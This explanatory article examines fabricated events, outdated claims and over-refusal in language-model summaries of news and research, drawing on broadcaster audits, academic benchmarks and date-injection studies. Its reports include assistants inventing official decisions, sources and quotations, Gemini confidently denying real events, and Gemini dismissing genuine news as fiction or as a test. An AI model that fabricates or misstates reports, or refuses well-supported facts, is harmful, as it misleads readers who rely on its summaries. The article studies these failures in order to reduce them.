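# Reducing fabricated events in language-model summaries of news and research

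## What a fabricated event is and how it gets into a summary

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Newsrooms, search companies, research staff and private users use these models to summarise news stories and scientific papers. Most of the summaries read well, but some report a court decision that no court has made or a trial result that nobody has published, or describe someone who left office last year as the current minister. Researchers call these errors "hallucinations". *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies the term to anything incorrect, self-contradictory or made up without a reliable basis. This category is too broad for practical work, because an invented ruling and an out-of-date job title have different causes and need different remedies. The following made-up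 example shows the difference.

### One article, four faulty summaries

Suppose that a local newspaper publishes this story on 6 October 2026:

> PORT ELLERY. A regional court will hear a challenge next week, on 14 October, to the city's plan to close the Marsh Lane ferry terminal. The dockworkers' union brought the case after the council approved the closure in June by nine votes to two. The union argues that the council skipped a public consultation that the law requires. The mayor supports the closure.

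On 7 October four models summarise the story, and each makes one mistake.

"The court has blocked the closure of the Marsh Lane ferry terminal" is the worst of them, since the court has not yet met. The sentence contains a *fabricated event*, which is an occurrence or outcome that a summary reports as fact although it did not happen or no available source reports it. The second half of the definition covers lucky guesses. If the court blocks the closure later in the month, the sentence will be true, but nobody had grounds for it on 7 October.

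Another model describes Marsh Lane as "the city's only ferry terminal with step-free access". That is correct, but it appears nowhere in the article. It is an *unsourced claim*, a statement that none of the summary's sources supports, whether or not it is true. An editor who has only the article cannot tell such a claim from an invention, so she has to look it up.

"Mayor Daniel Hale supports the closure" is an *outdated claim*, a statement that was true at an earlier date but that the summary presents as true now. Hale was mayor until May, when Ana Ruiz replaced him. The article names neither of them, so the claim is also unsourced, and the labels can overlap.

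The last summary repeats the article's statement that the council approved the closure "by nine votes to two". The reporter made a mistake; the council's minutes record seven to four. The summary is *faithful*, which means that the source text supports it, but it is false because it does not match what happened. Comparing it with the article will not reveal the error.

### Where researchers draw the lines differently

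People disagree about whether the sentence about step-free access is acceptable. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count as hallucinated any part of a summary that the input document does not support, except paraphrases and whatever a reader can infer from the document. They nonetheless defend additions that are true, pointing out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game and that a summary for a particular audience draws on knowledge of that audience. But they concede that their field has no consensus on whether to tolerate such additions. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) makes the same distinction for individual names, sorting those a summary adds into correct and incorrect ones.

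For news, the stricter rule is easier to justify. Readers cannot see which details came from the article, and the same background knowledge that lets a model add a correct remark about access can also lead it to name the wrong mayor. The rule is also not very restrictive, because a summariser can keep the remark if it finds a source for it.

Outdated claims raise a separate dispute, which depends on the *training cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. This date is approximate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but describes its knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. For the newer Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026. A model with that cutoff learned that Hale was mayor of Port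 Ellery but not that Ruiz took over.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, so it would not count the Hale sentence as one. Its example of a different kind of error is a model with a September 2023 cutoff that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. The answer is wrong but agrees with everything the model had available. The paper separates the two kinds of error because their remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents made-up content but does not add the missing knowledge, which a current document would supply.

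*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea precisely. Let *a(t)* be the correct answer to a question at time *t*, *c* the model's training cutoff, and *n* the present. The fact has drifted for that model when *a(c)* ≠ *a(n)*. A wrong answer to a question about a drifted fact can be "stale recall", such as naming Tuchel, a former coach of Paris Saint-Germain, as the club's coach in 2026, or "confabulation", a name that matches no recorded holder of the post. Both mislead readers, but the difference matters to engineers because stale recall shows that the model has learned something about the post and needs newer information.

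### Three settings

Which of these errors a model can make depends on the text it receives. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of factuality tests, scores models separately on answering from a supplied document, with a search tool, and from memory. The scores are separate because a model that summarises a document well may do badly on questions from memory, and vice versa.

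When a user supplies the document, the model can contradict it, add to it, or repeat its mistakes. Where the document omits a detail, the model can fill it in with outdated information. For example, the Port Ellery story mentions a mayor without giving a name, so the model may name a former mayor. An advantage of this setting is that anyone can compare the summary with the document.

Summarising search results relies on *retrieval*, which means finding documents by search and placing them in the model's input. All the errors that can occur with a single document remain possible, and the search can also select the wrong documents or miss relevant ones. It may return a story from March in which Hale is still mayor, or a report on a different ferry dispute, which the model then merges with this one. It may also miss a notice that the court has moved the hearing. On the other hand, if the search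 finds the council's minutes, the model can use them to correct the vote count, which it couldn't do from the newspaper story alone.

A model that answers from memory has no source text, so nobody can test its answer for faithfulness to one. If a model with a training cutoff of January 2026 is asked what the court decided about Marsh Lane, any definite answer is a fabrication, because its training data contains nothing on the case. A model answering from memory can also repeat mistakes from published sources in its training data, with no way to trace them to the original page.

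The sound response to that question is *abstention*, which means declining to answer, or to assert a particular claim, because the evidence is insufficient. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) places abstention on a scale from 0 for a full answer to 1 for a full refusal, with partial answers in between. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts replies that carry caveats or answer only part of a question. In a summary, the model usually decides whether to abstain one claim at a time. It can give the date of the hearing, the parties and the union's argument, and decline only to state a result.

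*Over-refusal* means abstaining, or calling something unconfirmed, when the available evidence is sufficient. For example, the court might rule on 20 October and publish its judgment, yet a summary written from that judgment the next day might describe the outcome as unknown. A reader who then believes the case is still open is as misinformed as one who read about an invented ruling. A model might also dismiss the newspaper story as fiction because the story's date is after the model's training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists over-refusal among the harms that can follow from a flawed notion of the current time.

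### Four routes to error

The labels described so far classify a finished sentence but don't explain how the error arose. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) criticises the usual division between faithfulness and factuality for conflating the source of an error with the standard used to judge it. Prevention depends mostly on the source.

A model that invents a court ruling is usually filling a gap in the source from memory. Models produce likely continuations, and stories about court challenges tend to end with a decision. Maynez and colleagues observed that most summarisation systems of the time learned by maximising the probability of a reference summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness. In the collection of BBC articles they used, the reference summaries were introductory sentences by journalists, which often contained true information missing from the rest of the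 article, so systems trained on them learned to add information. General-purpose models have since replaced those systems, but Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, still lists both the prediction of probable words and the mismatch between texts and their reference summaries as causes. A supplied document can also lack the information a model needs, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) devotes a category of test questions to values missing from such a document. Common grading schemes also encourage invention by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance.

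Outdated claims arise when the model treats old information as current. Its training data spans many years, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models treat all of it as if it came from the same time. Adding newer training data does not always correct this. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model has stored both the old office-holder and the new one but gives the old one by default, even though the right prompt can recover the new one.

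A trained model also has no clock. Without a date in its input, it cannot determine whether 14 October has passed, and it may describe the hearing as upcoming long after the court has ruled. Developers commonly supply the date in the *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer or provider places before the user's message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* describes this practice for the Claude apps and adds that updates to those prompts do not apply to the API, which other firms' software uses to call the model. *Dating the Model* (2026) documents that some providers insert a date into API requests without showing it to the user. A developer may therefore not know whether the model has one.

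A model can make errors without adding outside material, by inferring more than the text supports. Maynez and colleagues reproduce a BBC story about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won his party's vote to be its candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary said that a "Nigel Goldsmith" had already been elected mayor. The forename wasn't in the article, but the victory was, and the summary presented a win in the party vote as a win in the mayoral election. A summary of the Port Ellery article would make a similar error if it stated as fact that the council skipped the consultation, which the article reports only as the union's argument. Cossio also lists unsupported causal links. A summary might state that the council voted for closure because the mayor wanted it, though the article reports the vote and the mayor's support without connecting them.

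Researchers use two terms that roughly separate this route from gap-filling. *Intrinsic* hallucinations misrepresent what the source contains, and *extrinsic* ones add claims the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates them with an article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article offers no evidence either way. Every summary needs some inference, and it is sound when it follows from the source, as "a large majority of the council" follows from a vote of nine to two. A summary goes wrong when it states what is usually true in similar cases as though the article had established it.

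In the remaining example, the model gets the vote count wrong because it relied on a bad source. Correcting the count can itself count as an error. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user who asks where the games took place according to that document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but has hallucinated by their definition. They leave it to each application to decide whether following the source or stating the truth matters more. A news summariser can often avoid the choice by attributing the figure to the newspaper, which keeps the sentence accurate even if the minutes show a different count. Retrieval makes errors from bad sources more likely, even as it makes the other kinds less likely. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns outdated search results that override answers the model would otherwise have got right.

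A single mistake can involve several routes. The model wrote "Mayor Daniel Hale" because the article left out the mayor's name and the model filled it in from outdated memory. Either a rule against adding names or a current source would have prevented the mistake. The table gives the most direct remedy for each route.

| Route to error | Port Ellery example | Step that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
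| Filling a gap from memory | "The court has blocked the closure" | Supply sources, tie each claim to one, and withhold claims that have none |
| Taking an old state of affairs for the present | "Mayor Daniel Hale" | State the current date and retrieve recent sources |
| Inferring more than the text supports | "The council skipped the consultation" | Mark what the sources leave unconfirmed, and check each claim against its passage |
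| Relying on a bad source | "By nine votes to two" | Compare independent sources, then attribute the claim or withhold it |

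## How often summaries of news and research are wrong

Published error rates for AI answers about the news run from under 5% to nearly 60%. Most of these rates count invented details together with outdated facts, missing links and thin context, and none measures how often models fabricate events. One of the highest comes from a test that did not involve summarising.

### The EBU and BBC study

The best-known figures come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, which the organisers had chosen from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate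 the tariffs?" Some added questions of local interest. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI systems from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

A total of 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to the local ones, without knowing which assistant had written each answer. They judged accuracy (with a separate question about direct quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. They also looked for editorialising, where the assistant adds words that imply a view the cited source does not express. For each point they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists went by the facts as they stood on the day of the answer, so a death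 toll that rose later did not count against an assistant. Project teams then checked every significant issue for evidence, which would have removed false alarms but was less likely to catch errors that a journalist had missed.

Forty-five percent of the answers to core questions had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, accuracy problems 20%, missing context 14%, and opinion presented as fact 6%.

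Much of the sourcing figure comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims, often by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suspect that the request for the broadcaster's own sources may have encouraged this. According to the study's raw counts, the other three assistants together had significant sourcing problems in 365 of 2,034 answers, or 18%. Gemini did best on the general accuracy question, with significant issues in 14% of answers, compared with 16% to 20% for the others. When problems with quotations are included, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%.

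The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives the rate as "45% of the time". That is a loose reading of the result, because the 45% includes answers that get every fact right but offer no source. The 20% figure is more relevant to invented events.

### How much of the error is invention

Even the 20% figure covers several kinds of error, and the broadcasters did not publish a separate figure for invention. The EBU and BBC's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), distinguishes fabricated facts from out-of-date information, muddled chronology and misreadings of a cited source, but it gives only examples of these errors, not counts. So at most 20% of answers contained a seriously misleading invented fact or quotation. The real share is probably well below that, because the main report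 names outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems.

Two of the errors were fabricated events, or close to it, because ChatGPT reported official decisions that nobody had made. When the BBC asked about bird flu, ChatGPT described orders to keep poultry indoors in places such as Shropshire. Shropshire had no such order at the time, and the BBC article that ChatGPT cited did not mention one. In an answer for the Canadian broadcaster CBC, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists.

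Some answers were wrong because they were outdated. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in an answer to at least one broadcaster. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Asked who had won Portugal's legislative election, Copilot described the 2024 vote instead of the one held in May 2025. In an answer to the BBC, it relied on a 2006 article and described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way.

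The figures for quotations come closest to measuring invention separately from other errors. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed statements to the Unite union and the city council that did not appear in its cited sources. But the 12% also includes real quotations with altered wording or the wrong speaker, so it too overstates the rate of fabrication.

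The study also counts denials of well-established events as accuracy errors, along with inventions. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent over nine months on the International Space Station after planning to stay for eight days. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of all questions, so cases like this are confident denials rather than refusals.

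The overall rate also depends on which questions people ask. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The audit's organisers had to choose the core questions well in advance, so they could include fewer developing stories. An audit of breaking news alone might have found a higher rate.

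### What has changed since the first BBC round

The BBC ran an earlier round on its own, using answers from December 2024, and published it in February 2025. According to the German broadcaster DW, almost a fifth of the answers in that round that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Only the BBC's part of the second, international round is directly comparable with the first. Between the two, the share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share presenting opinion as fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the share with inadequate context fell from 22% to 13%.

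The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%. Much of that change came from Gemini, which dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a fall of six points, but it would not normally produce the overall fall of 14 points. The first round used paid or enterprise versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which may hide some progress. The second round also asked less about fast-moving stories, which may exaggerate the improvement.

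In October 2025 the EBU wrote that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round appears to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU event in July, still relies on the October 2025 figures.

A Polish company repeated the exercise on a smaller scale. Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, which studies press readership, put 60 queries each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and presented the results in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports for the company that 46% of answers had at least one significant error, 27% had serious sourcing problems and 19% had serious accuracy problems. These totals nearly match the international ones, but the results for individual assistants differ.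 ChatGPT had significant errors in 55% of its Polish answers, compared with 36% in the international study, while Gemini's rate was 57%, compared with 76%. The Polish sourcing figure also appears to leave Gemini out. The results list "no sources" for Gemini instead of a percentage, and 27% is roughly the average for ChatGPT and Perplexity. In the international study, those two assistants had serious sourcing problems in about 19% of answers. The close match is therefore partly a coincidence, though both studies found that serious problems were common.

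Outdated material is also still a problem. In July 2026 the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published a study of the sources that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use for news. Vivien Benert, one of the study's editors, says in taz's *Studie zu KI-Quellenauswahl* that many of the sources were not current, even though the prompts asked for the day's news.

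### A month of news from Québec

Unlike the broadcasters, who asked about particular topics, journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked chatbots to choose the news themselves. He describes the results in *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, which Bizcommunity republished from The Conversation. Every morning in September 2025, he gave seven systems the same prompt in French, asking for the five most important news events in Québec that day, with a three-sentence summary of each and the address of at least one specific article. He used paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a version of Copilot that his employer provided, and the free versions of DeepSeek, Grok and Aria, a tool built into the Opera browser.

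Roy recorded 839 responses. He must have counted each news item separately, because seven systems on 30 mornings can give only 210 replies. The summary was accurate in 47% of cases, including four that were outright plagiarism, and only partially accurate in just over 45%. A complete and legitimate link accompanied 37% of the responses. Many of the other links led to an error page or to the front page of a news site. In 18% of cases the systems relied on government websites, lobby groups or imaginary sources instead of news media.

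One of the sources Gemini invented was a news outlet with the web address exemplefictif.ca, which means "fictional example". Gemini cited this outlet for a report that school bus drivers had called a strike on 12 September. School transport was disrupted that day, but the cause was that operators had withdrawn Lion Electric buses over a technical fault. Gemini gave a real disruption a familiar but false cause, and the citation made the claim look better supported.

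Other errors began with real reports. Grok wrote that asylum seekers sent to Chibougamau, in northern Québec, had been treated poorly. The *La Presse* article it relied on described a success, with job offers for 19 of the 22. Aria named the French cyclist Julian Alaphilippe as the winner of a race in Montréal, but the race he won was a similar one in Québec City two days earlier. Checking either summary against a report of the event would have exposed the mistake.

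A subtler problem appeared in 111 of the items, or 13%. Roy calls it the "generative conclusion", a closing sentence that places the story in a wider context nobody in the source had mentioned. ChatGPT ended an item about a road accident by saying the accident had reignited the debate on rural road safety. The cited article reported no such debate, and Roy knows of none. Some of these sentences are harmless commentary, such as a remark that bridge repairs highlight the difficulty of maintaining infrastructure. But a debate is an event, so the unsourced claim about one is also a fabricated event. Readers may well overlook it because journalists often end stories this way.

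Roy's results depend on one person's judgement and one region's news. His "partially accurate" category ranges from a serious misreading to an overly cheerful remark about the apple harvest, so the 47% is best read as the share of items he could accept without reservation.

### Same-day news in 2026

Newer systems do much better on narrow factual questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories between 9 and 22 February 2026. Each question had five possible answers and concerned a detail such as a place, date or figure. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, and Grok 4 was less than a percentage point behind. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90%, while GPT-5 reached 85.0% and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

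These scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy in some respects. A system that guessed at random would get 20%, and a model can use the listed options to work out what kind of detail to look for. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions in April 2026, accuracy fell by 16% to 17% on average. BBC stories are also easy for search systems to find, so chatbots might do worse on a local paper's report. And a chatbot can pick the right option while adding a false detail to its explanation, which a multiple-choice score doesn't measure.

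Accuracy fell much further when the question contained a mistake. The researchers changed a fact in each of a set of questions, as a user might after misremembering a story. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false fact 64% of the time. A reader who asks why the court blocked the Marsh Lane closure makes the same kind of mistake by assuming a ruling that does not exist. The same chatbot might have answered correctly if the reader had asked for the date of the hearing.

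### Events after the training cutoff

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models hallucinated in 57.33% of cases in a true-or-false test about news from after their training cutoffs. The paper studies summarisation separately, so this figure is not the share of news summaries that contain fabrications.

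The researchers gave each model short descriptions of news events and asked whether each was accurate. They used 2,801 descriptions of real events and a negated version of each, which another program had generated. They don't mention giving the models any articles or search results. If the models answered from memory alone, they should usually have abstained, so the test measures what happens when they give a verdict anyway.

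To allow for guessing, Alessa and colleagues also calculated a "strict accuracy", which credits a model only if it accepts the true description and rejects the negated version. Random guessing would score 25%. On news from after the cutoff, Llama-3-8B scored 21%, Llama-3.2-3B 15% and Phi-3-mini 8%. On articles from 2016 to 2020, well before their cutoffs, they scored 26%, 19% and 12%. These small models were little or no better than chance on old news, and only four or five points worse on news from after the cutoff.

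Many of the errors also came from labelling true events as false. Phi-3-mini labelled almost everything false, so it was right about 98% of the false descriptions of recent events but only 9% of the true ones. Llama-3-8B leaned towards "true", labelling 75% of the true descriptions correctly but only 42% of the false ones. On average, the three models failed to confirm 60.33% of true recent events, which is close to the headline figure. However that figure was calculated, it does not measure how often summaries contain invented events. A summariser also has the article to work from, and these models did not have that evidence.

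Alessa and colleagues also gave models source texts to summarize and measured how often the summaries changed the sentiment of the original, for example from neutral to negative. On average, 21.86% did, as judged by GPT-4o mini. A summary can change the sentiment without stating anything false, by leaving out good news.

### Research and specialist subjects

Summaries of research can be wrong without inventing an event. Suppose that a drug shortened migraines in a twelve-week trial of 80 adults. Summarising this as "the drug shortens migraines" extends the finding to children, longer treatment and patients unlike those in the trial. The EBU and BBC classify such errors as inaccurate scope or generalisation. In one of their examples, ChatGPT reported only seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, when seven was the number for the UK alone.

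Specialist subjects appear to be harder for language models than general news. Markowska reports at least one significant error in 60% of answers based on specialist magazines, which covered health, building and gardening, compared with 33% for national newspapers. The samples were small, and magazine advice is very different from a scientific paper. In medicine, Suzgun and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 30% to 50% of individual statements may lack adequate support from their accompanying sources. Unsupported statements may still be true, so this is not a rate of medical falsehoods.

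Invented references are a related danger because a title and an author make a claim look scholarly. The *Chicago Sun-Times* published an AI-generated summer reading list that included several nonexistent books, as Voitl and Roth (2026) recall in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*. In the broadcasters' study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. Such references are hard to count because a link may fail for other reasons, such as the model getting a real address wrong or the publisher moving the page. Roy's category of failed links covers both incorrect and fabricated addresses, so his figures do not show how many of the articles were invented.

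### Why the rates cannot be compared

The table shows why these results don't establish that errors fell from 45% in 2025 to 5% in 2026.

| Study | What counts as one case | What counts as an error | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | A complete answer | At least one significant issue, including poor sourcing | Four free assistants, May–June 2025 | 45% |
| Roy's test, in Bizcommunity | A three-sentence news item | A summary that is less than fully accurate | Seven paid and free tools, September 2025 | 53% |
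| Suzgun and colleagues | A multiple-choice answer | The wrong option | Six chatbots with web search, February 2026 | 4% to 31% |
| Alessa and colleagues | A judgement on a news description | What the paper counts as hallucination | Small models answering from memory | 57% |

The length of the text a study scores can greatly change the error rate it reports. Imagine a system with a 3% chance of a serious error in each sentence, independently of the others. About 9% of its three-sentence summaries would contain an error, compared with 37% of its fifteen-sentence answers. A study that scored the longer answers would report a rate about four times as high, even though the system is equally reliable per sentence. The definition of an error matters as much. In the broadcasters' own data, the rate is 45% if minor issues are excluded and 81% if they are included.

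As of October 2026, newer models have superseded all the models used in these studies, so none of the percentages describes a current product. The broadcasters tested Gemini with 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 as the default by the time the report came out. Roy used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By February 2026 Suzgun and colleagues could test Gemini 3, and two months later they used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders. Alessa and colleagues tested models that were small even for their time. The best evidence of a trend is still the BBC's comparison of its two rounds, because the same organisation judged both by similar criteria.

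### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

None of the four studies in the table covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The broadcasters considered including them but found that Google often showed none for questions about current news. According to Voitl and Roth, who draw on a report in *Wired*, the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary ruling in June 2026 that Google is liable for a series of false statements in AI Overviews. The court found that, besides displaying relevant links, the feature had misinterpreted online information and produced "independent, new, and substantial statements" of its own. A later decision could change the ruling. If the reasoning stands, a low average error rate would presumably do little to help a company whose summary makes a false claim about someone, since the court looked at the particular statements and at who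 had made them.

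## Telling the model today's date

Some of the errors in the broadcasters' study came from treating outdated information as current. For example, three assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. The easiest countermeasure is *date injection*, putting the current date into the text the model receives, usually as a line in the system prompt such as "Today is 7 October 2026".

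Many models that are given today's date in the prompt will repeat it correctly when a user asks for it. They are much less reliable at applying it to a question that doesn't mention time, and how well they do can depend on where the date appears in the prompt.

### Why the present defaults to the training cutoff

A model learns which years to treat as past or future from the tenses in its training text. People writing in 2022 use the past tense for 2015 and the future tense for 2030, and a model whose training data ends in 2022 does the same.

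To measure this, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models unfinished sentences of the form "In 2015 there" and varied the year. For each year *y* they compared the probability of a past-tense next word with that of a present or future one. The year that the model's grammar implies is the first *y* for which

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will).

They ran the test on 13 base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. On average, the implied year was within ten months of the end of the training data. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has data up to December 2023 and switched tense at 2022. The researchers also counted how often each year occurred with each tense in the training text of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Its developers trained it in two stages on different collections of text. The counts implied a later year for the second collection, and the model's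 implied year also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

In a second probe, the researchers asked OLMo 2 for the current year in ten different wordings. Before instruction training, its answers were scattered. After training on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time, the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, the model gave the current year as 2223.

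A model with a January 2026 cutoff and no date in its prompt will tend to write as though it were early 2026 or before, so it may still call the Port Ellery hearing upcoming after the court has ruled. If the model writes its own search queries, it may add the wrong year and retrieve stories from before the case began.

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes the model getting the year wrong. While helping with a script, the model wrote that some dates in 2025 were "far in the future" and attributed this to the clock on the user's machine. When the user asked for the current date, the model apologised for the error but then wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

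### Real news taken for fiction

More seriously, a model can reject accurate reports because their dates look impossible. The best-known case involves the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", according to his account on X, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025). He showed it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries, and it replied that they were AI-generated and listed the supposed giveaways.

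Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) attributes the episode to training data that ended in 2024 and the lack of an internet connection at the start of the conversation. The model accepted the date only after it gained access to current information. Its output then described "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025). In this conversation, at least, the user could not get the model to accept the date by stating the year and supplying a stack of supporting documents.

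Even with access to search, a model may not accept the current date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a first-hand account on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed before its answers in February 2026. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found current pages but wrote that their contents suggested "alternate reality or satire". Asked about an event involving the vice president, it described the search results as probably simulated. It treated the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it searched for scheduled events, as if the year were still in the future.

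According to the same account, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, such as the right name for the head of the department. The displayed reasoning is only a summary of the full text, so it may not show exactly how the model arrived at an answer. But a summariser that works this way may over-refuse by adding a disclaimer to a true report or rewriting it as a scenario. In another LessWrong post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), the writer of a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI describes using the model as an editor. The model's reasoning called the newsletter a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

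### What a date in the system prompt changes

These accounts cover a handful of conversations with one family of models. For a controlled test, van Adrichem and colleagues put the sentence "The current year is [year]" in the system prompt and repeated both probes for every year from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned one small version of OLMo 2 on prompts containing a similar sentence. This model gave the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense implied that year in only 1.7%. When the prompt set the year to 1988, the model gave the year as 1988 but still preferred the past tense for every year up to 2021. A version without this fine-tuning gave the prompt's year in 50.7% of cases, and its verb tense implied that year in 1.4%.

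Larger and newer models vary widely, and size alone does not explain the differences.

| Model | States the year in the prompt | Verb tense implies the year in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuned on dated prompts | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

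Qwen 3.5 27B scored highest on the tense probe, at 53.3%, and every other model scored below 40%. When the researchers fine-tuned models on text with shifted years, the tense matched the new year in only one of eight attempts. Editing the model's weights could change either the tense or the stated year, but never both.

The tense results are less worrying for a news summariser than they look. Most of the 351 years are decades away from the training data, while a summariser needs to move the present forward by only a year or two. The small OLMo model's implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, and it was correct when the prompt gave the year as 2029. The probe also examines only one word after a three-word opening, whereas a summary follows an article that has its own dates and tenses.

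Asking a model what day it is isn't enough to test date injection. The model can answer correctly and still write "the court will hear the challenge" about a hearing that took place last week.

### Models that know the new fact but give the old one

When a model adds background to a summary, it may use an outdated fact even though it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* measures how often a date corrects this. It covers 8,746 changes in who held a post, such as head of government, chief executive or head coach, and compares the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names. When asked a plain question, the models gave the old name the higher probability slightly more than half the time.

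The researchers then excluded changes for which a model could not produce the new name even when the question included a date. Of the remaining changes, 4% to 10% were true conflicts, in which the plain question favoured the old name and a dated question favoured the new one. A one-line date prefix brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. This test favours the prefix, because a change counts as a conflict only if a dated question already works. The researchers also tried to detect conflicts from the models' internal activity, but the results were close to chance. There is therefore no good way to tell which questions need a date, and the simplest policy is to include one every time.

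Wallat and colleagues tested a prefix giving both the date and the training cutoff on facts that changed in 2025 and facts that did not. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the gains were mostly small, possibly because some of the changes came too late for the models to have learned them. Knowing the date can help a model choose between two names only if it has learned both.

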